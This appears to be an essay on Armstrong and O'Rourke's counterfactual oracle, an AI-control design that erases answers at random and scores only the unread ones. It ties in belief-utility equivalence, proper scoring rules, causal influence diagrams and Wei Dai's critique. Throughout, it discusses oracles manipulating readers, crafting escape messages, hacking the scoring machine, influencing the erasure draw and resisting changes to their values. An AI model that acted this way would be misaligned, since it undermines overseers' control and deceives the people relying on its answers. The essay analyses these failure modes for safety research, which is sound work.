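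A reader who replied to *Utility vs Probability* had been working on the more general question of when a designer can replace any change in an agent's beliefs with a change in its utilities, and vice versa. The reply describes an agent with two actions, a list of possible worlds and a list of possible outcomes. The agent's prior, *p*, gives a probability to each world. Its utility function, *u*, gives a number to each outcome, regardless of which world produced it.

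A table of numbers, M, has one row for each world and one column for each outcome. Each entry is the probability of that outcome in that world if the agent takes the first action, minus its probability if the agent takes the second. Multiplying M by *u* gives a list, Mu, of how much better the first action is than the second in each world. Multiplying each number in this list by the prior probability of its world gives another list, p∗Mu in the reply's notation.

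This second list determines what the agent will do after any evidence. When the agent sees evidence, it multiplies each number by the probability of that evidence in the corresponding world, adds up the results, and takes the first action if the total is positive. (The reply's written definition uses the probability of the world given the evidence, but its algebra requires the probability of the evidence given the world.)

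With the plain answer as the first action, the ordinary oracle's list is 0.01 for erasure and −8.91 for a reader. It would answer plainly only after seeing evidence more than 891 times as likely in the erasure world as in the world with a reader. The modified oracle's list is 0.01 and 0. The list for an oracle certain of erasure is 1 and 0, which is 100 times the modified oracle's list, so the two oracles make the same choice after any evidence that is possible in the erasure world.

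Suppose a designer wants an agent with prior *p* to act as if its prior were *q*. The designer needs a new utility function, *v*, that satisfies this equation in every world:

Mv = Mu × *q* / *p*

If the agent should act as if a world were three times as likely as it believes, the difference in utility between the two actions in that world must be three times as large. The agent must give some probability to every world that is possible under *q*, because no utility function can make up for a *p* of zero in a world where the choice matters.

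There must also be a utility function that produces the required differences. As the reply notes, one always exists if M is right-invertible, meaning that no row of M is a sum of multiples of the other rows. This is possible only if there are more outcomes than worlds, and even then M may not be right-invertible. Each row is the difference between two sets of probabilities that each add up to one, so the row adds up to zero. If M has ten columns, it can therefore have at most nine independent rows. The reply's author expected M to be right-invertible in most practical cases because there would be more worlds than outcomes, but that would make right-invertibility impossible. Without it, the designer can still imitate some changes of belief but not all of them.

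A bet on a fair coin shows how the method can fail. The agent can bet on heads or tails, and the only outcomes are winning and losing. The designer wants it to act as if heads had a 90% chance, so the choice of bet should matter nine times as much when the coin lands heads as when it lands tails. But the utility function depends only on whether the agent wins or loses, so the choice matters equally in both cases, whatever utilities the designer assigns.

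The designer can solve this problem by letting the utility function depend on how the coin landed. Suppose a win is worth 9 more than a loss on heads, but only 1 more on tails. The agent still believes the coin is fair, but it bets on heads because the expected utility is 0.5 × 9 − 0.5 × 1 = 4 higher than for betting on tails.

Armstrong's version avoids the limit because its utility function may depend on X itself. The reply's author noted this difference at the start. An oracle's utility function therefore has to distinguish an erased answer from one that somebody read, even if the two outcomes are otherwise identical.

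The opposite method, replacing a change in utility with a change in belief, fails more often. A probability can make a difference between two actions count for more or less, but it cannot reverse the difference because it cannot be negative. For example, no probability of a reader will turn a preference for manipulating readers into a preference for answering them plainly. A probability of zero would leave the agent with no preference about the world with a reader. The reply's author thought that making some worlds indistinguishable given the evidence might avoid this problem, but had not worked out the details.

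Another reader asked whether the equivalence would let people describe anyone with different values as having the right values but false beliefs. The reader worried that people could then impose their own values under the guise of "correcting" those beliefs. The answer was that such a translation would not be easy, because turning an agent that maximises a complicated utility function into one that minimises it would mean "redefining the entire universe".

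## Whether acting as if one believes differs from believing

Armstrong's method depends on a contrast between a false belief, which he considers dangerous, and an as-if belief, which he considers safe. A commenter on *Utility vs Probability* objected that the contrast is empty. The objection has two premises:

- An agent with altered utilities makes the same choice in every situation as an agent with the corresponding false belief.
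- Two agents that make the same choice in every situation are equally safe.

If both are true, a designer gains nothing by avoiding the false belief. The commenter limited the claim to beliefs about things the agent cannot influence, which is also the condition for Armstrong's derivation. If altering the utilities avoids the failures that false beliefs cause, the two agents should act differently in some situation, and the commenter asked Armstrong to describe one.

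At first Armstrong could not. He replied that "I am in an impossible world" seemed a more dangerous thought for an AI than "I am in a world I cannot improve or worsen". He then admitted that his real reason was less principled. Every way he had heard of to give an AI false beliefs seemed to fail, so changing the utilities felt safer. The commenter asked again for a case and said Armstrong was at best obscuring the problem.

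His remark about impossible worlds identifies only a very narrow difference. If an oracle with altered utilities became completely certain that somebody had read its answer, it would have no preference, while the choice of an oracle with a false belief would be undefined. But an agent with imperfect instruments never becomes completely certain. As another reader told Armstrong, the deceived agent concludes that its senses are wrong when it sees proof of an "impossible" event, and the indifferent agent acts on the tiny chance that they are wrong.

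An agent can know the truth and still act like the agent that could not believe Kennedy was shot. Suppose the president's head of security has accurate beliefs, but its utility is the same in every world where an assassination happens. It sends the Secret Service home, as the deceived agent did. After the shooting, it knows the president is almost certainly dead, yet it spends its budget hunting for whoever forged the film, because its work can affect its utility only if the film is a forgery.

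An oracle that acts as if a belief were true therefore also acts as if what follows from it were true. Another reader asked Armstrong about an oracle that acts as if random noise had corrupted its message. Armstrong agreed that if a person replies to the message, the oracle will act as if some unknown process had let people recover the text, and may start writing to influence them. It will do this while knowing that such a process almost certainly doesn't exist. Until the reply arrives, it gives the process very little weight and behaves as its designers want. Armstrong proposed switching the oracle off before then, or changing its motivation. An oracle that actually held the false belief would need much the same precaution.

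### A coin that the agent can study

In another discussion, Armstrong gave the example of a designer who wants an AI to act as if a fair coin had a 2/3 chance of landing heads. If the designer sets the AI's prior for heads to 2/3, the AI will study the coin and the physics of tossing, and its posterior will move back to 1/2. If the designer instead doubles the AI's reward in the worlds where the coin lands heads, the AI will keep acting as if the chance were 2/3, however much data it collects.

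Whether evidence corrects a false prior depends on what the prior is about. One way to make the AI assign heads a probability of 2/3 is to mislead it about how the coin is made. Suppose it thinks the coin is equally likely to be fair or to be weighted so that it lands heads five times in six. Its probability of heads is then the average of 1/2 and 5/6, which is 2/3. Practice tosses will correct this belief. If five out of ten land heads, that result is 19 times as likely with a fair coin as with the weighted one, and the AI's probability of heads on the next toss falls to about 52%. After ten heads in twenty tosses, it is 50.1%.

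The designer could instead double the weight of every possible world in which the toss that matters lands heads. A world here is a complete description, including how the coin is made and how every practice toss turns out. After any evidence E, the AI's odds are then:

odds of heads = 2 × [P(heads) / P(tails)] × [P(E | heads) / P(E | tails)]

No evidence can remove the factor of 2 from the AI's odds on heads. If the coin is known to be fair, practice tosses have no bearing on the toss that matters, so the AI stays at 2/3 for heads. Suppose instead that a slow-motion film of the coin in the air makes tails four times as likely as heads. The true odds of heads to tails are then 1 to 4, and the AI's odds are 2 to 4. An AI with true beliefs and a doubled reward for heads also weighs the two sides 2 to 4. The two AIs therefore make the same choice after this or any other evidence.

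The commenter who pressed Armstrong had described this procedure, writing that the normal way to make X more likely is to raise the probability of each world in which X is true, which has the same effect as observing evidence for X. The coin example compares Armstrong's method with a different, clumsier edit.

Even if the coin example had succeeded, it would not have shown a difference for the oracle. Armstrong accepted that the two methods are the same when the designer sets the probability or the utility of an event to zero. The designer does this when making the oracle indifferent to every world in which someone reads its answer.

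### Why choices do not reveal probabilities

Armstrong's difficulty in finding a case reflects a known result in decision theory. Under his post, another reader recalled from Bernardo and Smith's textbook *Bayesian Theory* that probabilities and losses form a single whole, and that any division between them is arbitrary. Armstrong said this made sense.

In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran describes the orthodox view in decision theory, held by Leonard Savage (1954) and Richard Jeffrey (1965), that preferences between uncertain prospects are fundamental. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain axioms, a probability function and a utility function can represent them. Savage's theorem seemed to guarantee that only one probability function would fit, so that an observer could work out what someone believes from how they bet.

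Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, explains why the guarantee fails. It assumes that an outcome has the same utility in every state of the world. Suppose an agent gives state *s* a probability of p(s) and values outcome *x* at u(x). Choose any other set of probabilities, q, as long as none of the probabilities in either set is zero. Then:

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u(x)

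Utility scaling can be applied to every state at once. If one agent has probabilities p, and another has probabilities q and utilities p(s)/q(s) times as large in each state s, both assign the same expected utility to every option. They therefore make the same choices, and those choices satisfy the same axioms.

Baccelli illustrates the problem with an example, adapted from Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1990), in which the same choices fit two different probabilities. Dollars and euros stand in here for his two unnamed currencies. Suppose a woman is indifferent between receiving $1 if it rains and receiving $1 if it stays dry. An observer who assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to her infers that she thinks rain 50% likely. But suppose a dollar will buy one euro if it rains and half a euro if it stays dry. She is then also indifferent between receiving 1 euro if it rains and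 0.5 euros if it stays dry. An observer who assumes that a euro is always worth the same to her infers that she thinks rain 33% likely, by solving *p* × 1 = (1 − *p*) × 0.5 for the probability of rain, *p*.

As the economist Edi Karni put it, assuming that utility does not depend on the state is a convention with no consequences for choice. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler set up a version of Savage's theory in which utility depends on events and several probability functions fit the same preferences. They then offer economic reasons for selecting one.

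Armstrong's oracle breaks the convention by design, so Savage's approach would get its beliefs wrong. Savage called an event null if the agent never cares what it gets if the event happens, and his theory gives null events a probability of zero. The modified oracle never cares what it gets if somebody reads its answer. An observer using Savage's approach would therefore conclude that the oracle thinks nobody can read its answer, although its model gives a 99% chance that somebody will.

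Baccelli reports a common view among specialists that choices can reveal beliefs only about events the agent can influence. Armstrong's method requires an event that the agent cannot influence, so on this view it works only where choices cannot reveal beliefs. The two oracles behave differently once they have some influence. Suppose each finds a switch that raises the chance of erasure from 1% to 50%. The modified oracle scores 1 for a plain answer that is erased and 0 whenever somebody reads the answer, so it flips the switch to raise its expected utility from 0.01 to 0.5. An oracle that is already certain of erasure expects 1 either way and has no reason to flip the switch. Baccelli rejects the common view and argues that choices can sometimes reveal beliefs without any influence. But he finds that the problem is worst for expected-utility maximisers, the kind of agent Armstrong has in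 mind.

In the framework of Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker, an agent's probabilities and values can change together without changing its preferences. *probability is real and value is complex*, a LessWrong post, illustrates this by drawing each event as an arrow. The arrow's horizontal part is the event's probability, and its vertical part is the probability times the value, so the value is the arrow's slope. Turning all the arrows through the same angle changes every probability and value. As long as no arrow passes the vertical, their slopes stay in the same order, so the agent ranks its options as before.

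In the post's example, an agent chooses between a left path and a right path without knowing which of two worlds it is in. In Left World the left path leads to a golden city and the right path to bandits. In Right World the right path leads to a pleasant village and the left path to a swamp. Suppose the agent starts out giving all four combinations the same probability. A turn of 30 degrees, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to 100%, gives:

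| | Probability before | Value before | Probability after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left path, Left World | 25% | 1 | 11% | 3.73 |
| Right path, Left World | 25% | −1 | 39% | −0.27 |
| Left path, Right World | 25% | −0.5 | 32% | 0.06 |
| Right path, Right World | 25% | 0.5 | 18% | 1.51 |

Before the turn, the left path is worth 0.25 and the right path −0.25. Afterwards, they are worth 0.97 and 0.29. The agent goes left in both cases, but under the new probabilities its choice is evidence about where it is. Left World has a probability of 25% if the agent goes left and 69% if it goes right.

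Savage's axioms rule out this kind of exchange, which the post's author considers cheating. One commenter preferred to follow the physicist E. T. Jaynes and justify probabilities by the need for coherent beliefs, before considering any decision. Easwaran also proposes an alternative to starting from preferences and argues that it has advantages, but does not claim to have refuted the orthodox view. If probabilities do more than guide choices, two agents that make the same choices may still differ in ways that matter.

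### What else uses the probabilities

The equivalence holds between one set of probabilities and one set of utilities, and fails if either changes. Suppose the designers stop using an oracle for forecasting and instead have it book staff to read reports like those it used to write. An oracle with altered utilities has believed all along that such reports get read, so it books the staff, while one with the false belief that nobody reads them books none. This is the kind of case the commenter asked for, though it requires someone to change the oracle's goal from outside. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat such a change as an ordinary thing for designers to want, and devote part of their paper to making it smooth.

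Accurate probabilities are also useful to others. *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* asks why human preferences divide into beliefs and values when other divisions would fit the same choices. Its author suggests in the comments that evolution may have favoured people who start from common priors and differ mainly in their values, because they can share information easily, telling each other their conclusions without all the evidence. An oracle with altered utilities could likewise supply its probabilities to another system, whereas one with a false belief would pass on the error.

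Asking the oracle will not extract those probabilities, because it chooses its replies to maximise its utility. If someone asks whether anybody will read its answer, the modified oracle gains from accuracy only in the worlds with an erasure, where the accurate reply is "nobody", so it gives that reply, as does the deceived oracle. The decision theorist Robert Nau, whom Baccelli quotes, thinks that true probabilities make sense only as something basic that people tell us. That does not help with an agent that chooses its replies this way. The designers would have to read the probabilities inside the model, or build a channel that reports them regardless of the oracle's utility function.

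Armstrong later gave a better reason for preferring to change utilities. Anyone who changes one probability by hand has to adjust others to match, as the dark office example showed, whereas changing utilities requires no such adjustments. He conceded that changing a prior might be equivalent, but thought it still involved many more decisions.

Doubling the weight of whole worlds mostly answers this worry, because the resulting probabilities are always coherent, but they can still be wrong about other things. Suppose a coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 80% of the time. Doubling the weight of every world in which the next toss lands heads also raises the probability that the coin favours heads from 50% to 60%. An AI with a doubled reward would leave that probability at 50%.

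Changing the system's beliefs is also harder than changing its reward. To double a reward, the designer needs only a record of whether X happened. But few practical systems contain a list of worlds that a designer could reweight. Fake evidence could have the same effect, but it would have to support X without bearing on anything else. A forged memo that the readers have gone home would also be evidence about the building, the staff and the reliability of memos.

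False probabilities cause further trouble for a reasoner that takes shortcuts. A comment on *utility functions and probabilities are entangled* describes someone whose startup has a 10% chance of making $9 billion, but who would feel more comfortable imagining a 90% chance of $1 billion. Both come to $0.9 billion on average. Then evidence arrives that is twice as likely if the startup will succeed. The true probability rises to 18%, and the average to $1.64 billion. The imagined probability rises only to 95%, and its average to $0.95 billion, because matching the true average with a $1 billion payoff would take an impossible 164% chance of success.

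If someone now offers a guaranteed $1.2 billion for the company, a founder who cares only about the average payoff should refuse, but one who uses the comfortable figures would sell. Trading probability against utility exactly would avoid the mistake. Moving from 10% to 90% multiplies the odds of success by 81, so in the worlds where the startup would have succeeded, the founder would have to divide the value of everything by 81, including the $1.2 billion from the sale, and hardly anyone could keep doing that. According to the comment, nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to get each one right separately.

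### Whether the alteration survives

An AI that can improve itself might undo what its designers did. Armstrong argued that altered utilities are more likely to survive because they only give the oracle a particular set of values. Self-improvement might remove an odd feature built into the way the oracle makes decisions, he said, but an AI is much more likely to preserve its values.

For ideal agents, the equivalence also covers the choice of whether to become an ordinary oracle. Correcting the false belief in one oracle produces the same ordinary oracle as restoring the original utilities in the other. Both judge the change by its results in the worlds where the answer is erased. They foresee that an ordinary oracle would expect a reader and write a manipulative answer, which is worth nothing if erased. They therefore have the same reason not to change.

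Armstrong's claim is more plausible for systems that learn by correcting their errors. An AI that expects heads two times out of three predicts about 667 heads in 1,000 tosses. If 500 come up, a routine that compares forecasts with results will move the AI's probability back towards 1/2, whether or not this serves the AI's goals. The routine will not change how much the AI values heads in response to the same results.

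But putting the change in the reward does not guarantee that it will last. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a related method for switching an agent from one goal to another. The agent receives a one-off extra reward that makes up for whatever it loses by the switch, so it has no reason to resist. They acknowledge that an agent could delete this extra reward without expecting to gain or lose anything, and suggest slightly changing the amount to make the reward more stable.

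One critic of Armstrong's oracle proposal thought that separating an AI's beliefs from its actions was a bad idea in itself and would make the AI fragile. The critic remarked that people who believe one thing and act on another tend to end up in psychiatric wards. Another reader replied that such people are common, and gave the example of the many Christians who believe that the dead enter eternal bliss, yet treat a death as a tragedy and try not to die.

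Neither comparison fits the modified oracle, because its beliefs guide its actions in the usual way and only its utilities are odd.

The critic has a stronger case if an AI has no distinct beliefs and values. In the discussion under *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, two commenters argued about a dog that is jabbed with a hot poker whenever it barks. One said that the dog's values stay the same, because it still wants to avoid pain and has only learned that barking leads to it. The other thought it more likely that the jab weakens the connections that make the dog bark, and that this is not clearly a change in either its beliefs or its values. If an AI learned in this way, a designer could not change its values and leave its beliefs alone.

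### What counts as a belief

Whether the modified oracle really believes that nobody will read its answer depends partly on what a belief is. If a belief is just a pattern of choices, the modified and deceived oracles have the same beliefs as long as they make the same choices. Armstrong would then be wrong to say that his oracle is not fooled, but the false belief would be no more dangerous than the altered utilities.

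Many philosophers who define belief by behaviour also take desires into account, commonly by saying that to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. The modified oracle has unusual desires, which plain answers satisfy as well as any others could, even when someone will probably read them. Its behaviour is therefore compatible with an accurate belief that it probably has a reader. But an observer who has to infer the oracle's desires from the same behaviour faces the problem of the dollars and euros again. The observer could consider what the oracle would do with a different goal, such as booking staff. This is also a disposition, although the oracle may never display it.

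If a belief is a stored representation, as the definitions here assume, only the deceived oracle has a false belief. Designers who rely on this difference must be able to find the stored probability. That is easy in an expected-utility maximiser with an explicit table of probabilities, but much harder in a trained neural network, where the probability isn't written down explicitly.

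## The counterfactual oracle

In June 2015, Armstrong proposed a default rule for building oracles, based on the false thermodynamic miracle. Wherever the design allows it, the designer should pass the oracle's output through a random process that has a tiny chance of erasing it, and give the oracle a constant utility whenever the output is not erased.

Some designs do not allow a counterfactual oracle, because they score the oracle by how its readers react. One commenter asked why anyone would score an oracle that way, since people can react to a false statement just as they would to a true one. Armstrong replied that an accurate answer might list the positions of trillions of atoms, which no person could follow. A programmer might therefore require a person to confirm that the answer makes sense, which requires reading it.

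For these designs, Armstrong suggested isolating the first reader and making the oracle act as if a nuclear bomb will go off before that reader can speak to anyone else. The oracle then has no reason to influence anyone else, but it still has a reason to influence the reader, whose reaction decides its score. Another commenter pointed out that some answers depend on how likely a nuclear explosion is. Armstrong replied that the oracle's beliefs stay accurate. That is true, but the oracle chooses its answer to suit the worlds in which the explosion happens. If part of its score depended on whether the trains run tomorrow, it would answer as if the explosion had destroyed the railway.

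Some commenters expected that an oracle that acts as if nobody is listening would do nothing. One of them thought this would be a good way to fail, because a silent oracle manipulates nobody. Armstrong answered that the original utility function already gives the oracle a reason to send messages, and the alteration doesn't remove it. This works only if the original function assigns value to something other than the effect on readers. An oracle whose utility depended only on informing people would gain nothing from an answer that nobody reads. The designer therefore has to choose a utility function that rewards good answers even in the worlds where nobody reads them.

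### Question, answer, draw

Armstrong and O'Rourke supplied that reason in 2017 by having a machine score the erased answers. Their counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. A person asks for the value of some quantity F that will be measurable later, such as a company's share price in three months.
2. The oracle gives an answer, *o*.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the answer. It does so with a small probability, and the erasure event is called E.
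4. If the erasure happens, nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits three months, takes the true share price from a source that the designers chose beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to how close the answer came. The episode then ends.
5. If the erasure does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down immediately. Only then do people read the answer.

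This is the constant-utility method with erasure as the event that matters and zero as the constant. If the draw erases 1% of answers, people read the other 99%, and the oracle gets zero utility from those. It still has a reason to answer every question well, because it has to answer before the draw.

### A score that rewards the true expectation

The automatic system needs a formula that computes a reward from an answer and an outcome. A proper scoring rule is such a formula, S(F, *o*), whose expected value is highest when the answer *o* equals the forecaster's expectation of the outcome F. E(F) denotes that expectation, while E alone still denotes the erasure.

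A common proper scoring rule is −(F − *o*)², the squared error with a minus sign. Suppose the oracle thinks the share price is equally likely to be 4 or 10, so that its expectation is 7. Its expected scores are:

- answer 7: −(9 + 9) / 2 = −9
- answer 8: −(16 + 4) / 2 = −10
- answer 10: −(36 + 0) / 2 = −18

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. Suppose a project has a 90% chance of earning nothing and a 10% chance of earning 100, so the expected earnings are 10. If the oracle loses one point for each unit of error, it loses an average of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18 points by answering 10 but only 10 points by answering 0, so it would answer 0. If the penalty is the square of the error, it loses an average of 900 points by answering 10 and 1,000 by answering 0, so it would report its true expectation.

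Armstrong and O'Rourke give a recipe for a whole family of proper scoring rules. Take any smooth curve *g* that bends upwards everywhere, and let *g*′(*o*) be its slope at *o*. Then this formula is a proper scoring rule:

S(F, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (F − *o*) × *g*′(*o*)

If the oracle's expectation of F is *m*, its expected score is *g*(*o*) + (*m* − *o*) × *g*′(*o*). This is the height at *m* of the line tangent to the curve *g* at *o*. Because *g* bends upward, the tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at *o*. So the expected score is at most *g*(*m*), and it equals *g*(*m*) only when *o* = *m*.

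The curve *g*(*o*) = *o*² gives a score of 2F*o* − *o*², which equals F² − (F − *o*)². As long as the oracle's answer cannot change F, the F² term does not affect which answer is best, so this score and −(F − *o*)² favour the same answer.

### Why the best answer ignores its readers

The oracle's reward is the score multiplied by I_E, a number that is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not:

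R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

The expected reward for an answer is therefore:

P(E) × [expected score if the answer is erased] + P(not-E) × 0

The draw takes no account of what the oracle wrote, so P(E) is the same for every answer. As with any constant-utility agent, only the expected score in the erasure worlds can then affect the choice. Nobody reads the answer in those worlds, so the answer has no effect on F:

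E(F | E, *o*) = E(F | E) for every *o*

The oracle faces an ordinary forecasting problem about a quantity it cannot influence. Because S is a proper scoring rule, the best answer is *o* = E(F | E), the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

The company in the example will make a profit of 6 if the oracle publishes nothing, and 10.5 is the only prediction that would come true if published. With a reward of minus the squared error and a 1% chance of erasure, answering 6 has an expected reward of 0, while answering 10.5 has an expected reward of 0.01 × −(6 − 10.5)² = −0.2025. The oracle therefore answers 6, although it assigns a 99% probability to people reading this figure and pushing the profit up to 7.8. A small neural network that Armstrong and O'Rourke trained on questions of this kind learned to answer the same way.

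### Why an escape message earns nothing

Under the new reward, the oracle has already received zero by the time people read its message, and nothing they do can change that. The output *e* that gets the oracle released therefore brings it no more reward than any other message. If the draw erases the message instead, nobody reads it, and the automatic system compares *e* with the true share price, which a plea for freedom forecasts poorly.

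The design removes the oracle's incentive to look for harmful messages, but it does not penalise them. The oracle would lose no reward for an accurate answer that happened to mislead or frighten its readers. The design's safety therefore depends on such answers being rare when nothing selects for them. This is plausible if the answer is a share price, but less so if it is a long technical document.

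The most demanding assumption is that the oracle cannot manipulate the automatic scoring system. All of the oracle's reward comes from that system, so if some string of characters would trigger a bug that records a perfect score, an oracle capable of finding the string would send it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an arbitrarily capable oracle, so the scoring system has to withstand manipulation by one. Designers can make the scoring system extremely simple, which they cannot do with a human reader. It may only need to subtract one number from another.

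The source that reports the true value of F has to be trustworthy for the same reason. The oracle must also maximize only the reward for the current episode. If it maximized later rewards too, it could write answers that lead readers to give it easier questions. Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), a post that offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, lists this restriction among the requirements.

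The oracle must also be unable to predict the draw. If it knew that its answer would be delivered, every answer would be worth zero to it, and it would have no reason to prefer a good one to a dangerous one. Two separate problems are that the oracle might try to influence the draw and that people who lose an answer might ask a second oracle.

### Which questions the oracle can answer

Armstrong reminded people who entered his contest that every question must come with an automatic way of checking the answer. "Will this medical treatment work?" produces useful information only if, after an erasure, doctors actually test the treatment and the scoring system receives the result. Without that follow-up the oracle has nothing to forecast, so the quality of the answers people read depends on how carefully they would follow up on questions whose answers are erased.

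The person asking can get round some of these limits by committing in advance to what they will do if the answer is erased. Suppose a foundation wants to fund one of a million research projects and does not know which is best. *Contest* suggests that the foundation commit to picking two teams at random if the answer is erased, funding both for a year, and comparing their results. The foundation then asks the oracle which team would most consistently outperform a randomly chosen rival. The people who compare the teams supply the judgement, so nobody has to define good research in a formula. But the foundation has to fund and compare two teams after every erasure, which is expensive.

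Some of the entries applied the same idea to intellectual work. Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle to predict which posts would be the most highly rated on an AI safety research forum during some future period if nobody saw its answer. If the draw erases the answer, the researchers write their posts as usual, and a program measures how similar the prediction is to them. Otherwise, the researchers can read the predicted posts before anyone has done the research. Wei Dai noted that the oracle might write text that attacks the program measuring similarity, in which case the designers would need a cruder measure. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle asked what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves, and Wei Dai won the $350 prize in that category.

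Another entrant proposed that users commit to writing, after a week of silence from the oracle, the most useful message they could send to their past selves. They would then ask the oracle to predict that message. The entrant realized that a hostile AI that appeared during that week could write the message itself. An accurate oracle would deliver the AI's text to people in the present, even if the oracle had no bad motive. Wei Dai replied that the hostile AI would have to give up something in its own world to gain influence in a different one, where the erasure never happened. The danger is greatest for questions with long, open-ended answers, and hardly arises when the answer is a single number.

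### Asking for the likeliest outcome

The oracle can also answer questions whose answer isn't a number, such as which of several candidates will win an election. It gives a name, *x*, and a probability, *o*, that *x* will win. The quantity to forecast is 1 if *x* wins and 0 if *x* loses. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that their formula still works if the curve *g* rises as well as bending upwards. Whichever name the oracle gives, its best *o* is that candidate's true probability of winning. Its expected score is then *g*(*o*), so it does best to name the candidate most likely to win.

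Suppose three candidates have chances of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the score uses *g*(*o*) = *o*², which rises for positive numbers. The expected scores for naming each candidate with the correct probability are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, so the oracle names the favourite. If it exaggerated the favourite's probability to 80%, its expected score would fall to 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.8² = 0.16.

Ordinary squared error would fail here, even though it gave the same results as this rule for the share price. The expected scores would be −0.25 for the favourite, −0.21 for the second candidate and −0.16 for the third, so the oracle would name the candidate least likely to win. It can be more certain about a near-hopeless candidate than about an even contest. The two rules differ by F², which the oracle can influence this time by choosing which candidate to forecast.

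An oracle can also answer several questions in one episode. The reward adds up the separate scores:

R = I_E × [S(F₁, *o*₁) + S(F₂, *o*₂) + … + S(F*ₘ*, *oₘ*)]

After an erasure nobody has seen any of the answers, so no answer can affect the outcome of another question. Each score depends only on its own answer, and the oracle maximises the sum by giving its true expectation every time. The same draw has to cover all the answers, because if people could read the forecast for one company while the system scored the forecast for its main competitor, the oracle could use the first forecast to make the second come true.

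The oracle can write answers of any length. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, people read every answer, but the oracle has to choose it from a short list.

### The unread world as a twin

Two papers from DeepMind later analysed the design with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show what affects what and special symbols to mark an agent's decisions and the things it is trying to maximise. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proved a rule for reading an agent's incentives from such a diagram. Once any information that doesn't help with the decision is removed, the agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the agent's reward.

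An ordinary oracle's answer affects the world, because people read it. The state of the world in turn affects the oracle's reward, because the outcome determines whether the answer was right. The oracle therefore has both a reason to influence the world and a way to do it.

In this version of the counterfactual oracle, a biased coin chooses between a "read mode" and a "reward mode". In read mode, the reward is always zero, so the causal diagram has no arrow from the world to the reward, and the oracle has no reason to influence the world. In reward mode, nobody reads the answer, so the diagram has no arrow from the answer to the world. The oracle would still benefit from influencing the outcome, but it has no way to.

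The second paper, *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), shows both possibilities in a single diagram called a twin network, which represents the world as it is alongside the world as it would have been if something had gone differently. People read the oracle's answer in the actual world, so the answer affects that world. The reward depends on the answer and on the twin world, where nobody reads it. No chain of arrows leads from the actual world to the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world.

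The twin drawing shows the purpose of the design most simply, but nobody could build it exactly as drawn, because once people have read an answer, nobody can observe what would have happened if they hadn't. The coin makes the reward measurable because it sometimes leaves an answer unread, and people can then observe what happens.

A diagram supports a conclusion about safety only if it has an arrow for every effect. If the text of an answer can affect the machine that scores it, the diagram is missing an arrow, and in reward mode the oracle has both an incentive and a way to manipulate its score. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues acknowledge this kind of problem in their general discussion. They cite a 2014 demonstration in which the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game made the game run arbitrary code, which no ordinary diagram of the game would have shown.

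### A learner that trains on the erased questions

*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes a counterfactual oracle as a supervised learner that keeps training for as long as people use it. In supervised learning, a system receives many inputs, each with a correct output called a label, and a training procedure adjusts the system to bring its outputs closer to the labels. A random draw picks the questions the oracle trains on, and an erasure means that the draw has picked the current question.

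The oracle must not influence the labels, so a protected system holds the oracle's answer until the label is ready. People may see the question while they produce the label, but not the answer.

Ordinary supervised learning has part of this property. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues point out that a system whose training labels did not depend on its outputs will keep acting as if its outputs have no effect, even after people start to rely on them. The random draw addresses a different problem, which is that developers usually collect data before they train and release the system. The world may change after the data are collected, and the data may contain accidental patterns that do not hold elsewhere.

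Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes waiting until the system has answered a question to decide whether that question will count for training. If the system cannot predict the decision, the training questions are a random sample of all the questions, and nothing in a question can reveal whether it will count for training. A system that behaves well on the training questions must then behave well on the rest. Christiano thought most projects would not need to go this far, and doubted that researchers would ever have to use cryptographically secure random numbers to choose their training examples. He valued the method as a model for extreme cases, where a very capable system might exploit any difference between training and use.

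Christiano's guarantee covers how the system chooses its answers, but not what happens once people read them. It is also statistical. If the draw picks 1% of questions and the oracle gives a disastrous answer to one question in a million, that answer has a 99% chance of reaching readers before training can correct it.

The oracle's reward is always zero when people read its answer. This constant doesn't affect an ideal maximiser's choices, but training on it could mislead a learner. Zero is the highest possible score under the squared-error rule, so any answer that people read would be scored as perfect. The designers can avoid this by skipping the training step for those questions.

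Wei Dai at first thought the scoring would be secure, since the system only measures the distance between a stored answer and a label. Alex Turner, another researcher on the forum, objected in the comments that the scoring still happens in a physical machine that the oracle's output can affect. He argued that making the machine hard to hack still leaves the designers running a system "that is looking for ways to hurt you". Wei Dai asked whether the precautions at least made the risk much smaller, but then revised the original claim. Training might produce a model that tries to make its answer match the label, or one that tries to make the machine record a match. The two behave identically until the second finds a way to cheat. Even the first might break out of its box and change the label. The designers want a model that tries to match the label while acting as if it could not influence it,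 and Wei Dai considered that "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

This is a serious difficulty for the argument from incentives, because the proof that the best answer is E(F | E) applies to an oracle that maximises R, and training on R does not guarantee that the oracle will maximise it. Wei Dai listed other problems that the erasures do not solve. A hostile government or AI might one day take control of the source of the labels, and an oracle that foresaw this would predict whatever labels the new controller would supply. An oracle that could only roughly predict human behaviour might imitate a person with inhuman values. For these reasons, Wei Dai thought it wrong or misleading for Armstrong and O'Rourke to call their designs safe.

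### Erasing the answer only in the plan

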